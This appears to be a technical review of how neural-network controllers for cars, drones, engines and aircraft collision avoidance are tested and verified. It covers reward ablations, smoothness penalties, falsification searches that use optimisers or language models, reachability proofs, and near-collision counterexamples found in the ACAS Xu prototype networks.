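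In driving experiments, removing parts of the reward has large effects. *PerlAD* (2026) reports that training with a reward based on distance alone produced a low closed-loop score, which it attributes to the missing driving constraints. In *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025), a planner rewarded only for safety avoided collisions well but made slow progress, and scored 72.0 overall. Adding a reward for progress raised the score to 82.4.

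### Commands that alternate rapidly

A reward for following a target usually doesn't depend on how often the command changes. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) shows the consequence on a simple problem. The controller receives the distance to a target and outputs a correction, and the ideal correction equals the distance. Networks trained by reinforcement learning instead tended to output a large correction in either direction. They overshot the target, corrected in the opposite direction and kept oscillating around it.

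Steep slopes also amplify noise. If a cruise controller changes its command by 3 m/s² for every m/s of closing speed, a radar error that jumps between −0.1 and 0.1 m/s makes the command jump by 0.6 m/s². The car's mass smooths out most of this, so the gap hardly changes. The car may therefore still meet both ACC requirements while its actuators wear out. Detecting the fault takes an additional requirement, such as one on motor temperature or energy use.

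Mysore and colleagues tested their remedy on a quadrotor drone whose controller had to follow the pilot's rotation commands. They added two penalties to training, one for differences between the network's successive commands and one for differences between its commands in similar states. The table shows results from real flights.

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amperes) |
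|---|---|---|
| Conventional PID | 5.01 | 8.07 |
| Neuroflight, an earlier network | 5.19 | 22.87 |
| Penalty on successive commands only | 7.82 | 7.59 |
| Penalty on similar states only | 14.85 | 4.59 |
| Both penalties | 9.28 | 4.86 |

The new controllers used almost 80% less current than Neuroflight, whose rapid commands could overheat the motors, but they followed the pilot's commands less accurately. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties, because Neuroflight had a different, more complicated reward. Its figures also come from its developers' best single network, while those for the new controllers are averages over ten networks. A more controlled comparison in simulation used the same algorithm and simple reward with and without the penalties. Tracking was similar, but with the penalties the motors never exceeded 20% of full power.

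Engineers often smooth a conventional controller's output with a filter. When Mysore and colleagues added filters to a trained network on the simple problem, some caused overshoot and one caused a complete loss of control. The network had learned to control a plant without a filter, and a filter makes the plant respond differently.

Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that two standard learning algorithms still produce oscillating commands, and compared six ways of reducing them on five simulated tasks. Their own method penalizes only changes between successive commands. It reduced a measure of rapid variation by 63% on average, largely without reducing the reward. The penalty also has an indirect effect on similar states. Ahn and colleagues prove that

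$$L_S \le 2L_T,$$

where $L_T$ is the average squared difference between successive commands, and $L_S$ is the average squared difference between commands in two states that lead to the same next state. If nearby states often lead to the same next state, the penalty therefore makes the network less sensitive to noise as well.

Ahn and colleagues increase the penalty gradually, so that the network can learn the task before it has to act smoothly. For one algorithm on a simulated four-legged robot, this gave an average total reward of 4,251, compared with 3,656 with no penalty and 2,572 with the full penalty from the start.

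Smoothing does not work everywhere. *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning* (2025) tested similar penalties on a robot arm that overshot its target. The penalties did not fully stop the oscillation, and the success rate was highest without them. But the benefit can be large where switching wears out equipment. In *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), smoother control of a building's heating and cooling reduced equipment switching by 60%.

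### Noise, disturbances and the real plant

A controller can work well in training but later have to work with worse sensors or a different plant. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests VLA models on simulated robot tasks by changing one factor at a time: object layout, camera position, the robot's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background or sensor noise. The network and the task stay the same, so a lower success rate must come from the change.

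*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that sensor noise reduced π0's success rate by 14.8 percentage points and that of OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA model, by 20.4. A new model, w²VLA, lost only 0.5 points. But when the camera moved, w²VLA's success rate fell by 78.8 points to 9.8%, so resistance to one disturbance is weak evidence of resistance to another.

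*RobustVLA* (2025) found that small errors in how the robot carried out its commands, such as those a badly calibrated motor or a delay might cause, also led to large failures later in the task. Its remedy is to train the network against the most damaging small disturbances that an algorithm can find. This protects against the types of disturbance used in training, which an engineer has to choose in advance.

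Smoother controllers also perform better with noisy sensors, though partly because they perform better without noise too. Ahn and colleagues added random errors to the hopping robot's sensor readings, each up to half of that reading's usual standard deviation. The average total reward fell 49% for the plain controllers, from 2,658 to 1,343, and 42% for the smoothed ones, from 3,002 to 1,743.

The gap between simulation and reality can be much larger. Ahn and colleagues trained plain controllers in simulation to move a robot arm's tip to a target. The tip got within 5 cm of the target in 88.5% of attempts in simulation, but in only 2.8% on the physical arm. For getting within 10 cm, the success rate fell from 100% to 8.3%.

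This comparison shows a gap but not its cause, because noise, friction, delay and many other things change at once when a controller moves from simulation to a real robot. One plausible cause is the plain controllers' rapid commands in simulation, which a real motor may be unable to follow. To separate the causes, researchers would have to add each difference to the simulator in turn, and they can do that only for differences they know about.

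### Which faults show without the loop

An engineer cannot find the states missing from the training data by examining the network alone, because the states the system reaches depend on both the network's commands and the plant. But after a closed-loop run reaches those states, the engineer can check the network's commands in them offline against a teacher's labels, as in DAgger.

Engineers can detect causal confusion by testing the network alone, but not on ordinary recordings, because the misleading cue usually matches the correct command there. They have to alter the input, for example by switching on the dashboard light in an image and changing nothing else. If the command changes, the network is relying on the light. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) uses this idea to measure how strongly a robot's commands depend on irrelevant parts of the image. A high value indicates a dependence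 that could cause control failures, which engineers can check for with a closed-loop test.

Knox and colleagues' comparisons require neither a network nor a simulator when the reward is hand-written. A flaw in the reward may also be detectable in the trained network. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) trained driving networks with the same design and data but three different rewards, and found that the networks differed in how much weight they gave to other road users. With the most complete reward, this weight tended to rise with collision risk (average within-scene correlation of 0.29). Such differences are a reason to examine the reward, but a network can give weight to a pedestrian and still not brake.

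An engineer can measure a network's slope and its sensitivity to noise offline, but whether the commands oscillate, and whether that overheats a motor, depends on the plant. An engineer can't detect a difference between the simulator and the real plant by examining the network alone, because the same weights may work in one and fail in the other.

### Why these experiments don't give failure rates

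Researchers usually choose conditions in which they expect the fault to appear. The robot that pulled books off a shelf succeeded in 44% of its tests because its demonstrations linked a white background with one kind of pull and every test had a white background. That rate measures how harmful the link was. Estimating how many robots have such a fault would require a representative sample of training datasets and of the places where robots work.

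Small changes to an experiment can also remove the fault. In Luo and colleagues' cube-stacking task, training with the Robometer reward raised the share of runs that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in one arrangement but eliminated this error in two others. Inferring a general failure rate from these results would require knowing how often each arrangement occurs in practice.

Knox and colleagues' survey better indicates how common flawed rewards are, because they did not write the reward functions themselves. They looked for every paper on reinforcement learning for driving at leading robotics and machine learning venues, added some from other respected venues, and chose ten of the 19 for detailed study. The flaws in seven of the nine rewards are therefore evidence that the problem was common in published research at the time. They don't show how many cars on the road had such a reward,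 or how many of the trained networks would have crashed.

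## Simulation searches for safety violations

The training experiments above begin with a fault the researchers chose. An engineer with a finished controller usually doesn't know whether it has a fault, but can use a program to search for an input that makes the system violate its specification. This search is called falsification, and an input that causes a violation is called a counterexample.

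### How a search works

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain the method with a simulated car that has an automatic gearbox and no neural network. Its speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The search controls the throttle, from 0 to 100, and the brake, from 0 to 325. A signal can have infinitely many shapes, so the search describes each drive with ten numbers. Seven are throttle settings and three are brake settings, at evenly spaced times over 50 seconds, with smooth curves in between. The search then works like this:

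1. Choose ten numbers and turn them into throttle and brake signals.
2. Simulate the drive.
3. Compute the robustness value, which here is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds.
4. If the value is below zero, stop and report the input as a counterexample.
5. Otherwise, use the values so far to choose ten new numbers that should give a lower one, and return to step 2. Give up after a fixed number of simulations.

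With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the car reaches 119.6 within the 20 seconds, so the robustness value is about 0.4. The third point is at 16.7 seconds, so the throttle is already closing at 20 seconds. With full throttle throughout, the car reaches 120.2 and the value drops to about −0.2, so the search has found a counterexample.

A drive that reaches 60 and one that reaches 119.6 both pass, but the robustness value shows that the second is a much better place to continue the search. For adaptive cruise control, the search varies the lead car's acceleration, looking for cases where the ego car comes too close or goes too fast.

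Search algorithms differ mainly in step 5. Nelder–Mead moves a small cluster of test points towards lower values. CMA-ES samples tests from a probability distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. Simulated annealing changes one test at a time and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. SOAR fits a statistical model to the values so far and restarts from new points. None of these algorithms requires the controller's weights or the plant's equations.

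### How units steer the search

The robustness value of the stricter ACC requirement depends on the choice of units, because it is the smaller of a distance margin and a speed margin. In a search, the units therefore also affect which drives the program tries next. Suppose the search has simulated two drives:

| | Smallest distance margin | Smallest speed margin | Robustness with speed in m/s | Robustness with speed in km/h |
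|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive A | 9 m | 1 m/s | 1 | 3.6 |
| Drive B | 3 m | 1.2 m/s | 1.2 | 3 |

With speeds in m/s, the search selects drive A and then makes the car slightly faster, whereas with speeds in km/h it selects drive B, in which the car came much closer to breaking the distance rule. If the driver has set the cruise control to 30 m/s, the speed margin is almost always close to zero on an open road, and a search could use all its simulation runs trying to break the speed limit.

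*Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) describes two main obstacles to searching for safety violations in systems with neural controllers. Some requirements join several conditions with "and", and running so many tests takes a lot of computation, especially with a large network. To address this, the paper uses a synthesized program in place of the network.

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called ForeSee that avoids comparing metres with metres per second. ForeSee picks one part of the formula to measure and only checks whether the other parts hold. For this ACC requirement, an engineer can more simply search for distance violations and speed violations separately, because a drive that violates either part violates the whole requirement, though this takes more simulations.

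### Networks against conventional controllers

Song and colleagues tested both kinds of controller on their nine plants, which include cruise control. They trained the networks by reinforcement learning with several algorithms, such as DDPG, PPO and A2C.

The fuel control system comes from Toyota. The driver's pedal and the engine's speed determine how much air enters the engine, and the controller sets how much fuel to add. The ratio of air to fuel must stay within 20% of a reference value for 30 seconds. The conventional controller has one part that corrects the measured ratio and another that estimates the incoming air. *Benchmarks*, a web page about four plants with neural controllers, gives the reference value as 14.7. The network it describes takes engine speed, throttle angle, air flow and measured ratio as inputs, and must meet a tighter limit of 15%.

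In the steam condenser, cooling water turns steam back into water inside a sealed container. The controller adjusts the cooling water as the steam flow varies. The pressure must stay within 0.5 of its target from 30 to 35 seconds after the start.

A pump fills the water tank at a rate proportional to the pump's voltage, and water drains through a hole at a rate proportional to the square root of the water level. Someone sets a desired level, and the controller sets the voltage. Song and colleagues required the level to be within 0.2 of the desired one during three separate one-second periods of the run.

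The first test gave every system 100 random inputs and checked the hard safety requirement, which a controller must never break. The networks did about as well as the conventional controllers on cruise control, lane keeping, the chemical reactor and fuel control. They did better on the condenser and the tank, and worse on automatic parking and the wind turbine.

Random tests often couldn't distinguish between the controllers, because on every plant at least one of them passed all 100. Passing 100 random tests is fairly weak evidence of safety. A controller that violated safety on 3% of inputs would still pass all 100 about 5% of the time.

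Song and colleagues then ran each of the four search algorithms 30 times per controller, with up to 300 simulations in each run. The table gives the result of whichever algorithm found violations most often.

| Plant | Runs with a violation by the conventional controller (of 30) | Runs with a violation by each network (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 16 | 1, 9, 25 |
| Lane keeping | 30 | 0, 30, 30, 30 |
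| Automatic parking | 0 | 30, 30 |
| Chemical reactor | 30 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Rocket landing | At least 20 | 30 |
| Fuel control | 11 | 0, 30, 30 |
| Wind turbine | 30 | 0, 0 |
| Steam condenser | 30 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Water tank | 30 | 0, 0 |

The searches found violations by eight of the nine conventional controllers and by 11 of the 23 networks. For the chemical reactor, every algorithm found a violation by the conventional controller in at least 28 runs, after 36 to 57 simulations on average, but no algorithm found a violation by any of the networks. In lane keeping, the searches found violations by the conventional controller and three of the four networks. In parking, both networks violated the requirement on the first simulation of every run, and the conventional controller never did.

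The networks do better on these counts, but the comparison isn't quite even. Song and colleagues tried various training algorithms, settings and rewards and kept the best networks, while the conventional controllers came with the plants. Retuning the condenser's PID controller for this requirement might well remove its violations.

The wind turbine results are also hard to reconcile. The networks did worse than the conventional controller on random inputs. The searches found no violations by the networks, even though such searches also begin with random inputs. The searches may have used differently shaped inputs, which could explain the discrepancy.

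### What "no violation found" means

In the fuel control results, how often the search found a violation depended heavily on the algorithm. Each entry is the number of runs, out of 30, that found one.

| Controller | Nelder–Mead | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Network trained with PPO | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Network trained with A2C | 30 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
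| Network trained with DDPG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nelder–Mead needed about seven simulations on average to find a safety violation in the PPO network, while simulated annealing found none in 9,000. Both the PPO network and the conventional controller are unsafe, but an engineer who used only Nelder–Mead would wrongly conclude that the conventional controller was safe, and one who used only SOAR would wrongly conclude that the PPO network was safe.

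The row of zeros for the DDPG network means that four algorithms found no violation within their budgets. This is better evidence of safety than a zero from one algorithm, but a fifth might still find a violation. Each of the four failed on at least one system where another succeeded. For example, CMA-ES had the best result on the conventional cruise controller but found no violation on the conventional wind turbine controller, where Nelder–Mead found one in all 30 runs.

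*RQ2*, a page of results on the benchmark's website, suggests that searches often fail on networks because the robustness value has more local minima and more sharp corners. A local minimum is an input where every small change raises the value even though lower values exist elsewhere, so a search that only follows falling values stops there. At a sharp corner, the value's slope changes abruptly.

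### Mixing the two kinds of controller

Since the networks and the conventional controllers failed on different plants, Song and colleagues also tried combining them. They tested three rules: averaging the two commands, choosing one controller at random at fixed intervals, and switching according to the situation. Under the last rule, one controller might take over when the error is large and the other when the plant is steady. The table again shows the most successful of the four search algorithms.

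| Controller | Cruise control | Fuel control | Chemical reactor | Water tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional alone | 16 | 11 | 30 | 30 |
| Switch by situation | 11 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Average of both commands | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Random choice every 0.1 s | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random choice every 1 s | 3 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Random switching ten times a second did at least as well as the other rules. The plant probably responds too slowly to follow each switch, so it effectively receives something like the average command. When switching happens only once a second, one controller has time to push the fuel mixture or the reactor away from its target before the other takes over. Song and colleagues attribute the poor results to inconsistent control.

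They recommend the hybrid that switches by situation, which did best in most cases across all their measures. On hard safety alone, the searches found violations by this hybrid more often than by the hybrid that averages, in both cruise control and the reactor. A switching rule is also additional software that can contain faults of its own.

### Guiding the search by neuron activity

To escape local minima, a search needs a criterion for trying inputs that don't look promising. *FalsifAI*, by Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, adapts one from ordinary software testing, where engineers measure how much of a program's code their tests have run. The FalsifAI tool measures which neurons in a neural controller the tests have activated, and how.

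Because a controller usually fails through a run of commands, the tool uses eight criteria that describe activity over time:

- At one instant, a neuron's output is above a threshold, or is among the highest few in its layer.
- Either of those conditions holds without a break for at least a set time.
- Within a set time, the output rises by a certain amount, falls by a certain amount, rises steadily or falls steadily.

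A cruise-control network may have a neuron that stays active only during long, hard braking. If no test has kept that neuron active for two seconds, the network's behaviour in that situation is untested, even if other tests have produced low robustness values. A new lead-car signal that keeps the neuron active that long is therefore worth investigating further.

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool as two nested loops. One searches for inputs that produce new neuron activity. The other starts from such an input and lowers the robustness value in the usual way.

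Zhang and colleagues tested FalsifAI on 18 networks that controlled a car's speed, an engine's fuel or a power converter. For the first adaptive cruise control requirement, it found violations significantly more often than Breach and S-TaLiRo, the two standard tools from which Song and colleagues took their four algorithms. *Time-Aware Coverage Criteria for Testing of AI-Enabled Hybrid Control Systems*, an earlier pilot on cruise control, also found that coverage raised the success rate.

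However, FalsifAI didn't always beat a version of itself that ignored the neurons and spread its tests over the space of possible inputs. Neuron activity was the better guide overall, but some of the improvement over the standard tools probably comes from spreading out the tests. A neuron can also be active in a way that no test has produced before while the car drives well, so new activity is only a reason to run a test.

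### Ruling out safe behaviour first

A search can also save simulations by skipping inputs that cannot cause a violation. Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025), in *RampoNN*, do this for controllers written as ordinary code. Such code has branches, for example one formula for the throttle above a certain speed and another below it. A controller with four branches that runs for ten cycles can go through them in $4^{10}$ ways, or about a million. RampoNN reduces that number as follows:

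1. For each branch, compute the lowest and highest command it can produce.
2. Starting from the possible states of the plant, compute bounds on all the states that could follow each branch.
3. From those, compute a lower and an upper bound on the robustness value.
4. If the lower bound is above zero, discard every sequence that begins this way. If the bounds lie on either side of zero, continue with the next cycle.
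5. Run an ordinary search on the sequences that remain uncertain.

The neural networks in this method model the plant and compute the robustness value. They use polynomials where most networks use ReLU, because polynomials give much tighter bounds. Loose bounds almost always include zero, so they rule out almost nothing. In the water tank test, the bounds for the smallest polynomial network enclosed a region 88% larger than the region found by sampling. The region was 324% larger for the smallest ReLU network and more than 200 times the sampled size for the largest ReLU network.

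RampoNN shortened the search by up to 98.27%. Of the four methods compared on an engine model with ten cycles, only RampoNN found the violations that require a long sequence of branches. S-TaLiRo without guidance reached the three-hour limit.

Tsujio and colleagues also used RampoNN while repairing a controller. The first version of the engine code had a single formula, and RampoNN found a violation in 40 seconds. They added a second formula for speeds above 80, which removed that violation, but after about a minute RampoNN found a new one in the transition between the two formulas. RampoNN ran for 17 minutes on a third version, which had four branches, and found no violations.

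None of this yet applies to a neural controller, which has no short list of branches. To apply it, an engineer would have to bound the network's commands over whole regions of states, as exhaustive verification methods do. The discarded sequences could also be unsafe if the plant model is inaccurate. Tsujio and colleagues assume a known limit on the model's error and widen their bounds to allow for it.

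### Competition results and language models

Every year, developers of search tools compare them on a shared set of plants in the ARCH-COMP competition. In 2026, each tool ran ten times per requirement, usually with up to 1,500 simulations. Most of the plants have conventional controllers, but one neural network controls the position of a levitating magnet and another controls a steam condenser.

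The magnet must follow a desired position that changes over time. If it is off by more than a small constant plus 3% of the desired position, it must return to within that tolerance in two seconds and stay there for one second. A second version of the requirement allows 4%, so violations are rarer and harder to find. The table shows how the contestants in Khandait and colleagues' competition did when the desired position took three constant values in a row.

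| Search | Successful runs at 3% (of 10) | Average simulations | Successful runs at 4% (of 10) | Average simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 10 | 277 | 4 | 358 |
| ARIsTEO | 10 | 129 | 1 | 305 |
| ATheNA | 10 | 53 | Not reported | |
| ForeSee | 10 | 127 | 5 | 809 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 10 | 76 | 0 | |
| GLLMPro | 10 | 158 | 10 | 170 |

The averages count only successful runs, which makes a tool that rarely succeeds look better than it is. ARIsTEO fits a fast approximate model to the system and searches that first. ATheNA lets an engineer add hints, such as lowering the desired position halfway through the run, and was the quickest at 3%. Ψ-TaLiRo had to split its 1,500 simulations among all the plant's requirements, which may partly explain why it found no violations.

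GLLMPro, the only tool to succeed in every run at 4%, uses the language model GPT-5 to choose the tests. It gives GPT-5 the requirement, the names and limits of the signals, and the robustness values of earlier tests. GPT-5 proposes up to eight new tests at a time, and an ordinary program removes any that are invalid or repeated before the simulations start.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built a similar tool, LLM-Falsifier. Its prompt also contains some of the plant's outputs and the moment when the robustness value was lowest. Using a smaller version of GPT-5 and at most 100 simulations per run, it ranked first on 14 of 21 requirements against the tools from the 2025 competition. On six requirements, its first test found a violation in all ten runs.

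Much of this comes from the names of the signals, because a model can infer without a search that pressing the throttle makes a car go faster. For the speed limit of 120, an even smaller model needed 25.2 simulations on average when the prompt only numbered the inputs, and it failed in one run of ten. When the prompt called them throttle and brake and stated the requirement, the same model needed 1.4 simulations and never failed.

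LLM-Falsifier was much less successful with the neural controllers. It found a violation of the 3% magnet requirement in one run of ten, after 97 simulations. Random inputs of a similar kind succeeded in all ten runs, after 39 simulations on average. LLM-Falsifier also found no violation at 4%, and none for the steam condenser. It did find a violation of a third, more specific magnet requirement at the first attempt in every run. A name such as "reference position" gives no information about which sequence of positions a trained network handles badly, because that depends on the weights.

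GLLMPro's results show that a language model can still be useful for such a controller. GLLMPro had 15 times as many simulations as the other tool, a larger model and simpler inputs, and the published results don't show which of these explains the difference in results. Both tools used models from 2025. In Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' tests, the most capable model generally did best, so newer models may need fewer simulations.

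The condenser network also shows that searches can miss a violation that exists. In 2026, none of the tools with a reported result found a violation in any run. But FReaK, which took part in 2025 and not in 2026, had found one in all ten of its runs, after an average of 45 simulations. FReaK fits a linear model to a few simulations in a transformed set of variables, then calculates which input should give that model the lowest robustness value.

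One method in the competition, Part-X, also estimates, with 95% confidence, what share of all inputs leads to a violation. For the condenser with freely shaped inputs, the upper limit of its estimate was zero to the reported precision, even though FReaK found counterexamples. For the magnet at 3%, it put the share between 48% and 88%, but random testing needed 39 simulations to find a violation, which suggests a share of about 3%. Teams could choose their own input shapes in this part of the competition, which may explain both mismatches. If so, the estimates hold only for the shapes that Part-X used.

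### What a counterexample proves

A counterexample proves that the simulated system can violate its specification. Anyone with the model can rerun the input to confirm the violation, regardless of which algorithm found it.

The rerun is worthwhile because the competition's organisers could not confirm some of the violations reported in the 2026 results. FalCAuN, for example, checks the signals only at separate points in time, so it can miss what happens in between and report a violation that isn't there. In another case, the throttle angle had to stay below 61.2 degrees. The submitted inputs did, but the file format rounded them to exactly 61.2, so the checking program rejected them.

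A success rate of 30 out of 30 measures how reliably a search algorithm finds a violation. It isn't the controller's failure rate in normal use, because the input that causes the violation could be one that occurs every day in a real engine or one that no driver would ever produce.

The counterexample also doesn't show what caused the violation. When Nelder–Mead finds pedal movements that push the PPO network's fuel mixture out of range, the cause could be a gap in the training, a flaw in the reward or badly tuned weights. The input may also be one that no controller could have handled. An engineer can test the last possibility with one more simulation, running the same input with the DDPG network. If the mixture stays in range, the violation was avoidable, but the engineer still doesn't know what is wrong with the PPO network.

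The time of a violation does not identify the wrong decision, which usually came earlier. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use the moment of lowest robustness only as a hint for choosing the next test. After running their searches, Song and colleagues write that researchers still need to develop methods for finding the root cause of a violation.

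## Proofs of safety and proven counterexamples

Formal verification covers every possible input, which a search does not. The usual method, reachability analysis, follows a set of plant states at once instead of simulating one run at a time.

### Following every run at once

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare programs that do this for neural controllers. One of their tasks is adaptive cruise control. The ego car starts 79 to 100 m behind the lead car at 30 to 30.2 m/s, and the lead car, doing about 32 m/s, begins to brake. For five seconds the ego car must keep the safe distance. A program can prove this as follows:

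1. Start with the set of all starting states.
2. Calculate bounds on the network's commands for every state in the set.
3. From the equations of motion, calculate a new set that contains every state the cars could reach in the next 0.1 seconds under those commands.
4. If the new set contains no unsafe state, return to step 2 with it.

After 50 rounds, the proof covers all of the infinitely many starting states in the range. The four programs compared took between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds.

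The exact set of reachable states usually has a complicated shape, so programs enclose it in a larger set with a simpler shape. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the system is proven safe. If it contains an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach that state.

Enclosures can grow very quickly. Suppose a car's speed is within 1 m/s of its target, and at each step the controller removes half the error. After one step the error is at most 0.5 m/s. But if a program bounds the speed and the command separately, it ignores how the command depends on the speed, so it must allow for a car that is 1 m/s too fast and speeds up by another 0.5 m/s. The bound then rises to 1.5 m/s. After ten steps the true error is at most 0.001 m/s, but the computed bound is 58 m/s.

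Good verification programs keep most of the link between state and command by bounding the command with a formula in the state. The bounds are still somewhat loose at each step, and the looseness adds up over a long run. Another remedy is to divide the starting states into small boxes and verify each one separately. For a quadrotor drone, one program used 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour.

### One output or the whole flight

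Verifying the network alone is easier, and much of the research on this uses networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, the system either advises the aircraft to turn left or right, at 1.5° per second (weak) or 3° per second (strong), or reports "clear of conflict". Its designers calculated a score for each of these five options in 120 million situations and stored the scores in a table.

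Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the table took up over 2 GB, too much for certified aircraft computers. The network they trained to imitate it needed only 2.4 MB but was 50 times slower. They solved the speed problem with an array of 45 small networks, each handling one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same altitude.

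A typical requirement is that such a network command a turn if the intruder (the other aircraft) is straight ahead and coming closer. This is an open-loop property, because it concerns a single output. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) used ten such properties, which make 186 checks across the 45 networks. When researchers first ran these checks, some took days and some never finished. By 2023 the competition allowed 116 seconds per check.

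According to *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), 34 of the 45 networks violate the property that a network should never rank "clear of conflict" as its worst option when an intruder is distant and much slower than the aircraft itself. One of these networks violates the property on at least 2.35% of the inputs it covers.

Neither result shows whether the aircraft will collide. A network that ranks "clear of conflict" last may order an unnecessary but harmless turn, and one that always turns away from an intruder straight ahead may turn back ten seconds later. The key requirement is that the two aircraft never come within 500 ft of each other at the same altitude. This is a closed-loop property because it depends on every command in the encounter and on how the aircraft moves in response.

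### Searching backwards from a near collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove the closed-loop property for the prototype's whole operating range. The aircraft's own speed could be anything from 100 to 1,200 ft/s and the intruder's anything up to 1,200 ft/s. Following all these encounters forwards, through 45 networks and for up to several minutes, would produce very loose enclosures. So Bak and Tran started from the near collisions and worked backwards:

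1. Divide all possible near collisions into small groups by position, speeds, heading, the last command, and whether the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other. With 500 ft squares, speed bands of 100 ft/s and heading sectors of 1.5°, there are 1,267,200 groups.
2. For one group, calculate where the aircraft were a second earlier. Under a known command the motion follows linear equations, so this can be done exactly.
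3. Round these earlier states to a grid and run the networks on every rounded state. Keep only the states in which a network would really have given the command in question.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, this group of near collisions cannot happen. If some remain at a distance of more than 60,760 ft (18.5 km), where every encounter begins, there is a path from a normal start to a near collision.

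Bak and Tran avoid the problem of growing enclosures by running the network on a finite list of points, so they never have to bound its output over a set of states. If different points in a set lead to different commands, they split the set instead of enclosing it in a larger one.

Bak and Tran's method is much faster than an earlier forward analysis, which took 227 hours of processor time on a simpler system with both aircraft at fixed speeds. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran's method took 61 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or at most about two hours of processor time.

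However, the proof applies to an altered system, in which the networks receive rounded states. A path to a near collision in the rounded system might not exist in the original, so Bak and Tran replay each such path with the original networks and no rounding. If the original stays safe, they make the grid finer and search again. They prove that this process ends with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a near collision in the original.

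They also assumed, in the system's favour, that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every command exactly and immediately. These assumptions weaken any proof of safety but strengthen a counterexample, because a real aircraft with noisy sensors and a slow pilot has a harder task.

### What the search found

The proof failed, usually within a minute, and the original networks had near collisions too. Bak and Tran describe four encounters in detail.

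| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | Commanded a right turn as soon as the intruder was in range, but still let it come within 309 ft |
| 114 | 1,100 | Turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path |
| 964 | 1,198 | Kept turning right until the end, while the altitude difference shrank to zero |
| 111 | 390 | Switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the near collision |

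In the second encounter, the intruder was approaching from behind and the aircraft was already clear of its path. Based on the starting positions and speeds, the intruder would have passed about 4,250 ft away if the aircraft had flown straight. Instead, the system commanded right turns for almost a minute, and the intruder came within 254 ft. Designers often judge collision avoidance systems by how much they reduce near collisions over many simulations. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well by that measure and still cause near collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

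The third encounter only just counts. The aircraft were 498.5 ft apart when they reached the same altitude, and the limit is 500.

Random simulation is a poor way to find such cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same ideal assumptions, 100 batches with both aircraft at the same altitude and 100 with a changing altitude difference. The same-altitude batches averaged 17 near collisions, or about one in 88,000 encounters. The changing-altitude batches averaged 0.07, or about one in 21 million, because the aircraft must also reach the same altitude just when they are close horizontally. In those 150 million changing-altitude encounters, no aircraft that had a near collision was itself flying faster than 343 ft/s, although the backward search found a near collision at 964 ft/s.

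Because most of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran then tried to prove safety for fast aircraft only. They proved that the rounded system is safe when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. The proof took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. It does not extend to much lower speeds, because the unsafe encounter at 964 ft/s came from the next speed band down.

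### The networks, the table or the operating range

A near collision under ideal conditions could happen because the networks copied the table badly, because the table itself contained bad advice, or because the operating range includes encounters that no controller could handle safely.

The system's commands were wrong in both encounters, because each near collision was avoidable. In the first, the aircraft would have stayed more than 4,000 ft from the intruder's path if it had begun a strong left turn when the system gave its first command, and kept turning. In the second, it only had to fly straight. Bak and Tran suggest that the first encounter could be fixed by extending the system's range so that the turn starts earlier, but the aircraft could have turned safely within the existing range.

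The range of speeds is still questionable. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standards for the ACAS X systems limit ground speed to 600 knots (about 1,013 ft/s), which the intruder exceeds in three of the four encounters. The prototype would still be unsafe under this limit, because the fourth intruder was flying at 390 ft/s and random simulation also found near collisions with intruders as slow as 928 ft/s. But nearly all the own-aircraft speeds for which Bak and Tran proved safety are above the limit, so applying it would remove most of their positive result.

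The networks are harder to separate from the table. Julian and colleagues simulated millions of encounters with sensor noise, using an updated table and three versions of their network array.

| Controller | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.47 |
| First network array | 1.85 |
| Trained without an abrupt penalty in the scores | 1.56 |
| Also trained with the system's later score adjustments | 1.45 |

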